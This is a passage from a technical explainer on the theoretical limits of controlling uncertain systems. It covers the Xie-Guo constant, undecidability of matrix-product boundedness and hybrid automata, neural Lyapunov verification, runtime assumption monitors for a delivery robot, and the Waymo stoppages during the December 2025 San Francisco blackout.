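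"No" in the table refers to the mean square, a strict standard. At p = 0.2, the best command multiplies the robot's distance from the line by 0.6 in 80 percent of steps and by 2.4 in the other 20 percent. Without any disturbance, the distance would shrink by about a fifth per step over a typical run. But six unexpected changes in a row, which have a probability of about one in 16,000, multiply it by 191. Rare sequences like this make the expected square grow, and they would also put the robot in the road.

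### A wholly unknown law of motion

So far the controller has known the possible gains and their probabilities. Xie and Guo (2000), in *How much Uncertainty can be Dealt with by Feedback?*, assumed far less. In their system,

x(t+1) = f(x(t)) + u(t) + w(t+1),

the disturbance w has some unknown bound, and f is a fixed function that the controller knows nothing about except that

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L·|x − y| + c

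for some constants L and c. The slope L measures how quickly f can vary, and c allows for jumps. Xie and Guo proved that a single feedback law can keep x and u bounded for every such function if and only if

L < 3/2 + √2, or about 2.914.

*Feedback Capacity over Networks* (2017) reports that this number is now known as the Xie-Guo constant.

The proof follows the width B of the range of offsets that the robot has visited. When the robot goes beyond this range by an amount G, the nearest offset it has visited before is at most G away. From what happened there, the controller can predict f to within L·G, leaving aside c and the disturbance. It then aims for the middle of the range, where the edges are farthest away. The robot arrives within L·G of the middle and the edge is B/2 from the middle, so the range can grow by at most L·G − B/2. In the worst case, therefore,

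B(t+1) = (L + ½)·B(t) − L·B(t−1).

Solutions of the form zᵗ satisfy z² − (L + ½)z + L = 0. For L above 1, the roots are real only if L is at least 3/2 + √2. Both roots are then greater than 1, and the range can grow for ever. For smaller L the roots are complex, so the formula oscillates and would eventually make B shrink. The range of visited offsets cannot shrink, so it must have stopped growing by then.

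The law f(x) = Lx + 1 illustrates both cases. If the robot starts at zero and nothing disturbs it, this controller produces the following offsets:

| Step | L = 2.5 | L = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 9.25 |
| 4 | 12 | 21.9 |
| 5 | 19.8 | 48.8 |
| 6 | 29.3 | 105 |
| 7 | 38.4 | 222 |
| 8 | 42 | 461 |
| 9 | 30.1 | 947 |

Boundedness is a weak guarantee for a machine that has to stay within a particular set of states. With L = 2.5, the offset never exceeds 42 again, so the system counts as stable. But if the offset is in metres, the robot left the pavement long before the offset got that large.

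The column for L = 3 shows one controller failing. To show that every controller fails, Xie and Guo construct f while the system runs. At a new offset, f can still take any value that differs from its value at the nearest visited offset by at most L times the distance between the two offsets. They choose the value that pushes the robot farthest out of its range. The controller's best response is to aim for the middle, and even then the range grows at least as fast as in the formula. Joining the chosen values with straight lines gives one fixed function that satisfies the condition and makes the controller fail.

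The theorem therefore concerns how fast a controller can learn a function f that doesn't change. If the environment replaces f during operation and the old observations become useless, the controller has to start learning again from its current state. On the other hand, the opponent tailors f to the controller, so the theorem guarantees that some function defeats each controller but doesn't establish how common such functions are. For example, a controller that tried fitting a straight line would identify f(x) = 3x + 1 after two different observations without disturbance.

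### Memory and dimension

The original controller may have to store more and more observations. *Universal Stabilization with Six Records* (Yao, 2026) proves that six observations and five auxiliary numbers are enough for every L below the limit. The controller sorts its observations by offset and deletes one whenever its two neighbours are at most 2R apart, where R is at least a sixth of the range. If seven observations survived, the first and third, the third and fifth, and the fifth and seventh would each be more than 2R apart. The seven would then span more than 6R, and so more than the whole range, which is impossible.

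In Yao's simulation of a voltage converter, the controller stored between two and six observations, while an older scheme with a fine grid stored 171 to 190. The largest voltage error of Yao's controller was comparable to that of two conventional PI controllers. A controller with six observations already reaches the Xie-Guo limit, so more memory cannot raise it.

With more state variables, the limit is lower. Liu (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Characterization of Feedback Capability for Fully Coupled Vector-Valued Nonparametric Systems*, treats the problem as a game between controller and opponent and proves that every number of dimensions d has its own critical slope. For two dimensions it lies between 1.4 and 2.914. For large d it is approximately

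1 + (ln d)/(2d),

which is below 1.141 for 100 dimensions and below 1.02 for 1,000. At or above the critical slope, every feedback law fails for some fixed function, even without disturbances.

A system with a slope below 1 stays bounded without any control, so in 100 dimensions learning f from scratch extends the tolerable slope by less than 0.141. This may be because a new state can differ from the old ones in many directions, so past observations are rarely close enough to help. Designers of complex machines therefore need to know something about the structure of f.

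### Growth faster than linear

A designer may know the form of f but not its strength. Consider

x(t+1) = θ·x(t)ᵇ + u(t) + w(t+1),

where the controller knows the exponent b but not the constant θ. Guo showed that with Gaussian noise the critical exponent is 4. Li and Xie, in *On Robust Stability of Discrete-Time Adaptive Nonlinear Control*, found the same limit for bounded noise and gave an elementary proof.

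Their controller estimates θ from the largest offset so far, because the disturbance distorts that observation least. If the disturbance is at most W, the error in the estimate is at most W/|x|ᵇ. For a growing sequence of offsets, this leads to

|x(t+1)| ≤ W·(|x(t)| / |x(t−1)|)ᵇ + W.

Apart from a constant, the logarithm ℓ of the offset then satisfies ℓ(t+1) ≤ b·(ℓ(t) − ℓ(t−1)). The corresponding equation, z² − bz + b = 0, has real roots only if b is at least 4. If b is below 4, the growth has to stop, for the same reason as in the Xie-Guo proof. If b is 4 or more, an opponent who chooses θ and the disturbances can defeat any controller, provided the offset starts large enough. Each offset is then at least a constant times the square of the one before, so the offset might grow from a thousand to a million to a trillion.

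Without the disturbance, the controller could determine θ exactly after a single step and handle any exponent. Guo points out that with the disturbance, the estimates of θ converge to the true value even while the system diverges. At each step, the growing offset amplifies the remaining error faster than the controller can reduce it.

The same equation appears when f is unknown but symmetric, so each observation at x also reveals the value of f at −x. Xie and Guo proved that knowing f is symmetric raises the critical slope from 2.914 to 4.

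Further unknowns lower the critical exponent. For two unknown constants, θ₁ multiplying xᵇ and θ₂ multiplying a smaller power xᶜ, Guo reports that no feedback law works if the polynomial

P(z) = z³ − bz² + (b − c)z + c

is negative anywhere between 1 and b. With b = 3 and c = 2 it equals (z − 2)(z² − z − 1), which is negative between 1.62 and 2. A controller can therefore stabilise a system with one unknown cubic term, but not one that also has an unknown quadratic term. With enough unknown terms, any exponent above 1 is too high in general.

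Liu (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Stabilization with an Unknown Growth Exponent*, studies the case in which the exponent is also unknown. A single observation cannot distinguish a larger θ from a higher exponent, so the controller has to compare observations at offsets of different sizes. The critical exponent drops from 4 to 3√3/2 (about 2.6), but it remains 4 if the controller has a finite list of candidate exponents. For example, a stabilizing feedback law exists if the exponent is known to be either 3 or 3.01, but not if it could be anywhere between them.

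Liu applies the result to fluid dampers, whose force grows with a power of the speed, but uses an approximation that updates the speed in discrete steps. A real damper only takes energy out of a moving body, which would slow down without any control, so the instability here comes from the time steps. *Is It Possible to Stabilize Discrete-time Parameterized Uncertain Systems Growing Exponentially Fast?* (2018) also shows that, for systems with linear parameters, the growth does not have to stay below a limit all the time.

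### Sampling intervals and data rates

In continuous time, Li and Xie note, a controller can stabilise the corresponding system for any exponent by steering back with an even higher power of the offset. In discrete time, the robot has to live with each command until the next one. Guo reports what this means for

ẋ = f(x) + u, with |f(x)| ≤ L|x| + c,

where f is otherwise unknown. The controller measures x every h seconds and keeps its command constant in between. A stabilising law exists if

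L·h < ln 4, or about 1.39.

If L·h is above 7.53, every law fails for some f, and the offset grows by at least a factor of L·h/2 per measurement. With L = 2 per second, measuring more often than every 0.69 seconds is enough, but no law works for every f if measurements are more than 3.8 seconds apart. If the environment becomes ten times steeper, both intervals become ten times shorter. The range between the two bounds was an open question when Guo wrote his survey in the early 2000s.

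The information in each measurement matters as well as its timing. Kostina and colleagues cite the data-rate theorem for a system x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + w(t+1) with a known constant a. If the controller receives R bits per step about the offset, it can achieve mean-square stability if and only if

R > log₂|a|.

Each step stretches the interval of possible offsets by a factor of |a|, and R bits can divide it into 2ᴿ parts. The controller keeps track of the robot only if 2ᴿ is greater than |a|. For a = 3.5, it needs more than 1.81 bits per step.

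Random gains make each bit less useful. Kostina and colleagues proved that, if a is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ² below 1, the controller needs at least

R ≥ ½·log₂[μ²σ² / (1 − σ²)],

and also at least ½·log₂(μ² + σ²). For μ = 2 and no variance, the limit is one bit per step. It rises to 2.0 bits at a variance of 0.81, 4.3 at 0.99 and 7.6 at 0.9999. At a variance of 1 no data rate is enough, which is the uncertainty threshold again. These are lower bounds, and the authors' own coding scheme is sure to work at a variance of 0.81 only with 7.6 bits. The figures are tiny compared with what a modern radio link carries, so a faster link rarely rescues a system that is close to the threshold.

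A sensor can also have a random gain. Suppose the robot's camera multiplies the true offset by a random factor with mean 1 and variance σ². According to *When multiplicative noise stymies control* (2016), a controller can stabilise the system if ½·log(1 + 1/σ²) is greater than log|a|. For a = 2, the condition holds when σ² is less than one third.

### Ways round the limits

Prior knowledge makes a large difference. *Robust Stabilization of Discrete-Time Linear Systems Requires Nonlinear Dynamic Feedback* (Shakouri, Heidema and van Waarde, 2026) assumes a fixed linear system without disturbances. The designer knows a closed, bounded set that contains the system, and each system in the set can be stabilised by some linear controller. The paper proves that a single feedback law then stabilises every system in the set, however large the set is.

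The controller has a finite list of gains, each with its own quadratic function of the state. It applies one gain and switches to the next if that gain's function does not fall as predicted. For x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) with a between −100 and 100, each gain works only for values of a in an interval less than 2 wide, so the list needs about a hundred gains. A slope of a = 100 is far above the Xie-Guo limit, but the controller can still stabilise the system because the system is known to be linear.

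The offset can grow sharply during the search. If a = 100 and the controller first tries a gain meant for −99, it multiplies the offset by 199 in one step. The system must also stay fixed long enough for the controller to find a suitable gain. If a instead took a new random value between −100 and 100 every second, with all values equally likely, its variance would be about 3,300, too high for any controller to handle.

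Better sensors can remove some of the unpredictability. With gains of 0.5 and 3.5 and p = 0.5, past surfaces don't help predict the next one, so a better adaptive law could not help. The critical number is 2.25. If the two surfaces looked different, and a camera identified the next one correctly nine times out of ten before the robot steered, the number would fall to 0.81.

Many machines also only need to work within a limited region, whereas the theorems require stability from any starting point. Suppose the robot's law has an exponent of 5 and θ is at most 2. Within half a metre of the line, the term θx⁵ is at most about six centimetres, so the robot stays within half a metre without any steering if no disturbance exceeds 40 centimetres per step. The impossibility proof starts from a large offset that this robot never reaches.

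The positive results can fail on real machines because they allow commands of any size. Take x(t+1) = 3x(t) + u(t), and suppose the motor can correct at most one metre per step. If the robot starts 60 centimetres off the line, full steering leaves it 80 centimetres off after one step and 1.4 metres off after two. The robot cannot recover from an offset of more than half a metre, even though the controller knows the law of motion exactly and nothing disturbs the robot.

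## Whether the guarantees can be computed

A guarantee requires a proof that the controller can handle every change on the designer's list. The proofs for the delivery robot were short enough to do by hand. Larger systems need a computer, and for some properties no program can find the answer in every case. For other properties a program exists, but its running time grows so fast with the number of state variables that it is of little use on a real machine.

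### The joint spectral radius

Suppose a system switches among linear modes in an order that the environment chooses. The joint spectral radius, which the sampling methods above estimated from data, is

ρ = limit, as t grows, of max ‖Aₜ···A₂A₁‖^(1/t),

where each A is the matrix of one of the modes and the maximum runs over all sequences of t modes. A value below 1 means that the system is stable, but when ρ equals 1, the state may or may not stay bounded. For example, a single mode whose matrix has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) has ρ = 1, but after t steps the top right entry is t, so the state can grow without limit.

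Blondel and Tsitsiklis (2000), in *The boundedness of all products of a pair of matrices is undecidable*, proved that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of matrices with rational entries, whether all their products stay bounded. The same is true of deciding whether ρ ≤ 1. A program may still settle the particular pair an engineer cares about.

The proof uses probabilistic automata. Such an automaton has finitely many states and reads a word letter by letter, moving between states with probabilities that depend on the letter. The question is whether any word takes it to an accepting state with a probability above, say, one half. Blondel and Tsitsiklis build a switched system with one mode for each letter and an extra restart mode, which doubles the probability in the accepting states and moves it back to the start. If some word has an acceptance probability of 0.6, that word followed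 by a restart multiplies the state by 1.2, and repeating the pair makes the state grow without limit. If no word's acceptance probability exceeds 0.5, no word followed by a restart can increase the state. An algorithm that decides boundedness would therefore also decide the question about the automaton, which is known to be undecidable.

Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda first proved in 1969 that the emptiness problem for probabilistic finite automata is undecidable, but Blondel and Tsitsiklis remarked that the published literature contained no complete proof. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* (Rote, 2024) gives three full proofs. The problem is undecidable even for automata with nine states and five letters. Adding the restart mode gives a switched system with nine state variables and six modes, so the obstacle also arises in small systems.

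### Certifying a stable system by longer products

A stable system can still be certified, because finite products limit ρ from both sides. The spectral radius of a single matrix is the size of its largest eigenvalue, which is the growth per step if the same matrix applies again and again. For every length t,

(largest spectral radius of a product of t matrices)^(1/t) ≤ ρ ≤ (largest norm of such a product)^(1/t).

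Take the earlier example of two robots that travel side by side and move to nine tenths of the leader's offset:

| Steps t | Number of products | Lower limit on ρ | Upper limit on ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.90 | 1.27 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.90 | 1.07 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.90 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

The upper limit is below 1 at four steps, which proves that the robots return to their lines whichever robot leads. If they moved to 99 percent of the leader's offset instead of 90 percent, the upper limit would not fall below 1 until 35 steps, which would require computing about 34 billion products.

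Jungers and Blondel, in *On the Finiteness Property for Rational Matrices*, use these limits as a stopping rule. The program reports that the system is stable once the upper limit is below 1, and unstable once the lower limit reaches 1. It fails to stop only if ρ is exactly 1 and no finite product attains that growth. An engineer would reject such a system anyway, because even a tiny error in the model could mean that the real system is unstable.

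Blondel and Tsitsiklis left open whether any algorithm can always decide if ρ < 1, and *A note on the Joint Spectral Radius* (2015) still listed the question as unknown. No algorithm can always decide whether ρ = 1. *It is undecidable whether the growth rate of a given bilinear system* (2022) explains that a program can approximate ρ to any accuracy, so a test for ρ = 1 would also decide whether ρ ≤ 1, which is undecidable.

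The stopping rule would always finish if every set of matrices had some finite product that attained the worst growth. According to *A Poincaré-Bendixson theorem for Bebutov shifts and applications to switched systems* (2026), Jeffrey Lagarias and Yang Wang conjectured this in 1995, but Bousch and Mairesse refuted it in 2002 for every dimension above one. In *Switched systems that are periodically stable may be unstable*, Blondel, Theys and Vladimirov proved that there are two 2 × 2 matrices for which every repeating sequence converges to zero but some sequence that never repeats does not. An engineer could therefore find a robot stable on every repeating pattern of two surfaces, and the robot could still be unstable on a pattern that never repeats.

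Computers work with rational numbers, and Jungers and Blondel did not know whether a counterexample with rational entries exists. They showed that all sets of nonnegative rational matrices satisfy the conjecture if all pairs of matrices containing only zeros and ones do, and proved that 2 × 2 pairs of this kind satisfy it. If larger pairs do too, ρ < 1 is decidable for nonnegative rational matrices, although ρ ≤ 1 is not. In *On the Joint Spectral Radius for Bounded Matrix Languages*, Bell, Halava and Hirvensalo (2010) report a similar result for environments that may switch only a fixed number of times, where convergence is decidable but boundedness is not.

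### Counting with clocks

Safety depends instead on whether the system can ever reach a forbidden state. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998; first presented in 1995) identified a class of hybrid systems for which an algorithm can always determine this. In each mode, each variable's rate of change must lie in a fixed interval, independently of the other variables. Whenever a variable's interval changes, the system must reset that variable to a new starting value.

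Physical quantities rarely meet the second condition. In one of the paper's examples, the water in a tank rises at 1 to 3 centimetres per second or falls at 2 to 4, depending on a valve. Turning the valve changes the rate but does not reset the water level. The delivery robot's distance from a parked bicycle is also not reset when the robot changes from drive to slow.

Without the reset condition, a single stopwatch is enough to make the question undecidable. A stopwatch is a variable that can run at rate 1 or stop, while an ordinary clock always runs. The proof stores a counter's value u as the clock reading 2^(1−u), so the counts 0, 1, 2 and 3 become 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 seconds. Adding one to the counter halves the reading, and subtracting one doubles it.

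To double a reading, the automaton works in rounds of four seconds, and every clock resets to zero when it reaches four. If clock c shows x at the start of a round, it reaches four with x seconds of the round left. The automaton starts the stopwatch from zero at that moment, so the stopwatch shows x at the end of the round. In the next round, the automaton pauses the stopwatch until c reaches four again, then runs it for the remaining x seconds, so the stopwatch ends at 2x. A similar procedure copies the result back to c. To halve x, the automaton picks an arbitrary reading, doubles it, and continues only if the result equals x.

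Two counters with these operations can carry out any computation. An algorithm that could always decide whether such a system reaches a given state could therefore decide whether any program halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

The construction requires perfect precision. A count of 50 corresponds to a clock reading of less than two millionths of a billionth of a second, so the slightest drift in a real clock would destroy the count. Henzinger and colleagues also note that systems in the decidable class can approximate systems with more general laws of motion as closely as desired. An approximation that allows more motion than the real system is safe to use, because the real system cannot reach any state that the approximation cannot reach.

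### Allowing a small error

In 2012, Sicun Gao, Jeremy Avigad and Edmund Clarke proposed accepting an answer that may be correct only for a slightly changed version of the problem. The engineer chooses a number δ > 0, and the algorithm returns one of two answers. "Unreachable" means that the system cannot reach the forbidden states. "δ-reachable" means that it can reach them if every inequality in the problem is relaxed by δ. When both statements are true, the algorithm may return either. The problem is called δ-decidable because an algorithm for this version always finishes, provided that all variables, the duration and the number of mode changes have known limits.

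For example, suppose wind pushes the robot sideways at a steady 0.49 metres per second in drive mode. Starting from the centre line, the robot approaches an offset of 98 centimetres and never reaches the kerb at one metre. With δ equal to one centimetre, the algorithm must return "unreachable" for any time limit, because the offset never reaches even 99 centimetres. With δ equal to five centimetres, it may return "δ-reachable", which is a false alarm but warns the designer that the margin is thin. The algorithm's only errors are false alarms of this kind, so an "unreachable" result proves that the robot in the model cannot reach the kerb within the time limit.

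The time limit is a drawback for a robot that works all day. A Lyapunov function V removes the limit, because the claim that V falls everywhere in a bounded region does not depend on how long the robot runs. A solver can check this claim directly, except close to the resting point, where the rate of change of V approaches zero and any fixed δ is too coarse.

### What a grid costs

A decidable problem may still take too long to solve. Reachability on a grid, the method behind the largest recovery sets, has to store and repeatedly update a value at every grid point. With 100 points per axis, four bytes per value and a billion updates per second, the costs are:

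| State variables | Grid points | Memory | Time for one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10⁶ | 4 megabytes | 0.001 seconds |
| 6 | 10¹² | 4 terabytes | 17 minutes |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 400 million terabytes | 3,200 years |

The computation needs many passes. A drone that moves freely in space has twelve state variables, for its position, orientation, velocity and rate of rotation, which puts it beyond the last row of the table. Faster computers help little, since each extra variable multiplies the amount of computation by 100.

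Discrete systems have the same difficulty. With ten states and five actions, an environment has 500 possible transitions. If the model contains 50 of them, each subset of the other 450 is a possible deviation, which makes about 10¹³⁵ deviations. The synthesis method for the robustness set Δ avoids listing them all, but it may also have to examine exponentially many subsets of safe states.

Lyapunov functions of a fixed form take much less computation to find. A quadratic function of ten variables has only 55 coefficients, and for linear modes a computer can efficiently find suitable coefficients if they exist. But a stable system may have no quadratic Lyapunov function, as with the two robots. This limitation is hard to avoid in general. Blondel and Tsitsiklis cite a proof that no algorithm can approximate ρ in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's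 size) unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

### Adding functions only where they help

Path-complete graphs combine several quadratic functions, which allows a trade-off between accuracy and computation. The standard way to improve such a certificate is to use a separate function for every possible sequence of the last ℓ modes. The resulting bound on ρ converges to the true value as ℓ grows, but with six modes, ℓ = 5 already requires 6⁵ = 7,776 functions.

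*Iterative graph lifting for automatic design of path-complete stability certificates* (Ninite and Jungers, 2026) starts with a small graph and adds functions only where they may help. After computing the best functions for the current graph, the program finds the tight inequalities, those with no slack left in some direction. If two arrows with tight inequalities leave the same node, one function has to satisfy two demanding conditions at once. The program splits that node into copies, one for each node its arrows lead to, so that each copy has fewer conditions to satisfy. If no node has two such outgoing arrows, the limit equals ρ and the program stops.

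In tests on 500 random systems with six modes and two state variables, the new method never needed a larger graph than the standard method for the same accuracy, and needed a smaller one in 46 cases. In one of these it used 36 functions instead of 7,776. The slowest case for the standard method took 2,165 seconds, compared with 10.5 for the new one. On a system with ten modes, the new method reached a limit of 2.564 with 73 functions in under 40 seconds, while the standard method had reached only 2.587 with 1,000 functions after half an hour.

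These results suggest that many modes are manageable when the state has few variables. For 454 of the 500 systems, the standard method was just as compact, so the large savings are limited to a minority of hard systems. Ninite and Jungers also have not proved that their program always stops or that its limits converge to ρ.

### Learning a Lyapunov function and checking it

Nonlinear systems often need a more flexible V than a quadratic function, and a neural network can represent one. Training usually adjusts the network, often together with a neural controller, until V falls at many sampled states. The aim is to certify as much as possible of the region of attraction, the set of starting points from which the system converges. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) points out that samples cover only isolated points of a continuous space. V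 could rise between them, so a separate check has to cover the whole region.

A network with one neuron shows how this check works. Let the robot drive on the pavement that falls away on both sides, with the network as its steering, so that

ẋ = 0.5x − tanh(2x).

For V = x², V falls at a positive offset whenever ẋ is negative, and by symmetry the negative side behaves the same way. If x lies between l and h, then 0.5x is at most 0.5h and tanh(2x) is at least tanh(2l), so

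ẋ ≤ 0.5h − tanh(2l).

| Range of x (metres) | Upper limit on ẋ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 | 0.30 | Split |
| 0.1 to 0.55 | 0.08 | Split |
| 0.55 to 1 | −0.30 | Proved |
| 0.1 to 0.325 | −0.03 | Proved |
| 0.325 to 0.55 | −0.30 | Proved |

Computing the limit is called bound propagation because, in a larger network, the program passes such limits from each layer to the next. Splitting the undecided ranges is called branch and bound. With several state variables, the ranges become boxes, and the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of variables. However, the program splits boxes only where its limits are too loose, instead of using an equally fine grid everywhere.

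This simple version can never prove anything about a range that starts at zero, because its upper bound there is 0.5h, which is positive. Bounding the slope solves this problem. Between 0 and 0.5 metres, tanh(2x) has a slope of at least 0.84, so ẋ ≤ −0.34x and the whole range passes in one step. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) derives bounds of this kind from first and second derivatives. Each box takes slightly longer to check, but far fewer are needed. The paper argues that plain interval methods often give useless bounds on large regions, and that solvers for logical formulas about real numbers do not scale.

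### How far verification has come

Most earlier work relied on such solvers or on other computationally demanding optimisation methods. In 2024 Lujie Yang and colleagues trained neural controllers together with Lyapunov functions, then checked them using bound propagation and branch and bound on graphics processors. Their examples included a drone confined to a vertical plane, a system with six state variables. They also certified controllers that use a second network to estimate the state from sensor readings, and said they were the first to do so.

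Their approach checked how V changes from one time step to the next. In continuous time, the rate of change of V contains derivatives of the network, so the verifier has to compute limits on those derivatives too. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) extends the verifier α,β-CROWN to do this. During training, its method also estimates the boundary of the region of attraction, uses that estimate to decide where to concentrate samples, and enlarges the training region as the controller improves. On several nonlinear systems, the resulting regions had 5 to 150,000 times the volume of those from earlier methods. Verification was up to 40 to 10,000 times faster than with dReal, a solver based on δ-decidability.

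When there are many variables, such gains in volume correspond to much smaller gains in width. With six variables, a region with 150,000 times the volume is only about seven times as wide in each direction. A large speed-up may also allow only a few more variables. If each extra state variable multiplied the computing time by 100, as it does on the grid, a program 10,000 times faster could handle only two more in the same time.

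Verification time also affects the choice between approaches. A certificate for a neural controller covers one set of network weights and one model. If the network keeps learning during operation, or the robot gets different tyres, engineers must repeat the check. This favours the Simplex architecture, whose proof does not cover the main controller.

A series of tests on systems of increasing size would show whether verification scales. For example, researchers could certify two, four, eight and sixteen robots that travel side by side and react to their neighbours. Each doubling of the number of robots would multiply the verification time by roughly the same factor if growth is polynomial, but would roughly square it if growth is exponential. At each size, the certified region would have to contain every state the robots need, including offsets up to the kerb and the strongest expected wind,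 since a region can be thousands of times larger than an earlier one and still be too small. Polynomial growth up to several dozen state variables, with networks that steer well enough to be useful, would be strong evidence that engineers can certify neural controllers for machines more complicated than a single drone.

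## Whether the assumptions hold in the field

Even a complete computer proof holds on a real street only if its assumptions are true there, and researchers differ on how far engineers can ensure this. Li and colleagues want researchers to state every assumption precisely enough to test it. Leahy and colleagues consider some divergence from the model inevitable and ask how the system can notice it and what it should do next.

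### Which assumptions researchers write down

Li and colleagues read 104 papers from 2014 to 2024, of which 43 were on verification, 36 on control and 25 on runtime assurance. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees and gave each one or more labels. For example, a time limit on a camera's object detection gets both the timing and perception labels. This produced 637 labels for assumptions and 496 for guarantees. The percentages below are shares of these labels, not of papers.

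| Type of assumption | Share | Example for the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8 percent | The wheels grip as they do in the equations |
| External constraints | 19.0 percent | Nobody approaches faster than 1 metre per second |
| Physical | 18.7 percent | The robot starts within a metre of the centre line |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5 percent | The camera locates the centre line to within 5 centimetres |

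Assumptions about the environment and other agents, classed as external constraints, make up 7.1 percent of all labels. Among the guarantees, safety is the most common at 27 percent, while resilience accounts for 4 percent (about 20 labels) and stability for 3 percent (about 15). Li and colleagues conclude that most of this research establishes properties under nominal conditions rather than after a disturbance or failure. They also found perception assumptions less often with safety guarantees than with performance claims, although missing an obstacle is an obvious way for a robot to become unsafe.

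The counts cover the assumptions that authors state, which may differ from those their guarantees depend on. If a paper proves that a robot stays on the pavement but never mentions the camera the real robot relies on, it adds nothing to the sensing count. A low count can mean that authors forgot an assumption or that their result did not need it. The counts also weight every assumption equally, although one false assumption can void a guarantee even if the others are true.

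Li and colleagues caution that they labelled the assumptions by hand and that their broadest label, "system abstraction", may have absorbed some assumptions about sensors and neural networks. They searched for particular keywords and left out papers without obvious guarantees, so the low figure for stability may partly result from how they selected papers. Authors may also omit assumptions for lack of space, and engineers may check conditions in deployed systems that no paper mentions. The survey is good evidence that published guarantees seldom come with sensor requirements a buyer could test, but it doesn't measure how often assumptions fail in use.

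One of the surveyed papers, by Liren Yang and Necmiye Ozay, makes an assumption that can be tested. Its safety guarantee allows sensor readings to go missing, as long as no more than a fixed number are missing in any window of a fixed length. If the limit is two missing readings in any ten, a simple counter can detect a third within the same ten as soon as it happens.

### Watching the assumptions during operation

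In the car industry, the conditions a driving system is designed for are called its operational design domain. They can include the type of road, the area, the weather and the time of day. A delivery robot's domain might be pavements at least two metres wide, in daylight and above freezing. The robot can check these conditions with a map, a clock and a thermometer before it sets out. Leahy and colleagues want a similar concept for machines in less structured places, such as people's homes, where conditions vary in different ways than on roads.

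Assumptions about how people behave need to be checked continuously. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues, 2016) describes a simulated delivery robot with an obstacle coming towards it. At design time, a program called a model checker goes through the possible behaviours of the robot and the obstacle and confirms that the robot is always standing still when the two meet. This requirement is known as passive safety. The result depends on an assumed top speed for the obstacle, so a monitor compares this assumption with what the robot observes in operation. In the example, the assumed top speed is 0.2, but the obstacle can reach 0.25. The monitor reports the violation, and the robot goes into a safe state.

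The monitor in a Simplex system checks whether the fallback can still recover from the robot's current state. The monitor built by Aniculaesei and colleagues instead checks whether a premise of the proof holds, so it can raise an alarm while the robot is still far from danger.

Some assumptions are hard to measure. A neural network that recognises pedestrians works best on images like those in its training data, and no single sensor reading shows whether today's images are similar enough. Engineers therefore use detectors that score how unusual each image is and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. If such a detector wrongly flags one percent of ordinary images and the camera takes ten a second, it raises a false alarm every ten seconds on average. Waiting for five flagged images in a row makes false alarms rarer but delays a true alarm by almost half a second. It also prevents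 fewer false alarms than it would if the errors were independent, because successive images are similar and the detector tends to flag them together.

The model can also be wrong when the image is familiar. If the robot's brakes wear out, the street looks the same as before. Leahy and colleagues point out that neither these detectors nor ordinary runtime monitors are designed to recognise that a model no longer matches the machine or its surroundings. A monitor also cannot determine the response, so engineers have to define and verify it separately. If a monitor detects that a vehicle brakes less sharply than required, for example, the vehicle could brake earlier in future, stop altogether or drive only in easier conditions.

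### How early the alarm must come

An alarm helps only if the fallback takes over while it can still recover:

detection delay + switching time < T,

where T is the shortest time in which the state can leave the recoverable set.

Suppose the robot is driving at its top speed of 1.5 metres per second, and its proof assumes that nobody approaches faster than 1 metre per second. Someone now runs towards it at 3 metres per second. As calculated for the fallback controller, the robot has to start braking while the runner is at least 5.6 metres away. The gap closes at 4.5 metres per second, so if the camera first sees the runner at a distance of g metres,

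T = (g − 5.6) / 4.5.

The monitor needs time to measure the runner's speed. If each measured position can be wrong by up to 10 centimetres, two measurements a tenth of a second apart give a speed that can be wrong by up to 2 metres per second, which is too inaccurate to distinguish a runner from a walker. With 0.4 seconds between the measurements, the error is at most 0.5 metres per second, which is accurate enough. If switching to the fallback takes another 0.1 seconds, the total delay is 0.5 seconds.

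| Distance at which the camera first sees the runner | T | Does the robot stop in time? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 metres | 0.97 seconds | Yes |
| 8 metres | 0.53 seconds | Yes |
| 7 metres | 0.31 seconds | No |
| 5 metres | None | No, even with an instant alarm |

If the runner comes out from behind a van five metres away, the state is outside the recoverable set before the monitor has anything to measure, so a faster monitor cannot solve the problem. The robot has to pass the van at 0.88 metres per second or less to stop in time despite the delay.

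Aniculaesei and colleagues allow for delay with a buffer. Their robot brakes when the gap falls to

v·t + w·t + b,

where v is the robot's speed, t its braking time, w the assumed top speed of the obstacle and b a buffer that they determine by experiment. The buffer is necessary because the robot receives each position one time step late. The term v·t is cautious, since a braking robot does not keep its full speed. For the delivery robot it gives 2.25 metres instead of the true 1.125. But a delay of half a second uses up 2.25 metres when someone is running towards the robot, twice what this caution provides, so the buffer has to cover the rest.

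Some assumptions cannot be tested until the system relies on them. A robot may detect that wet leaves have weakened its braking only when it is already too close to a bicycle to stop. To find out earlier, it would have to brake lightly from time to time or slow down wherever its camera shows leaves.

### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday, 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that it affected 130,000 customers at one point. Driverless taxis run by Waymo, an Alphabet company, stood in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing. Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) reported that Waymo suspended its service in the city until Sunday evening.

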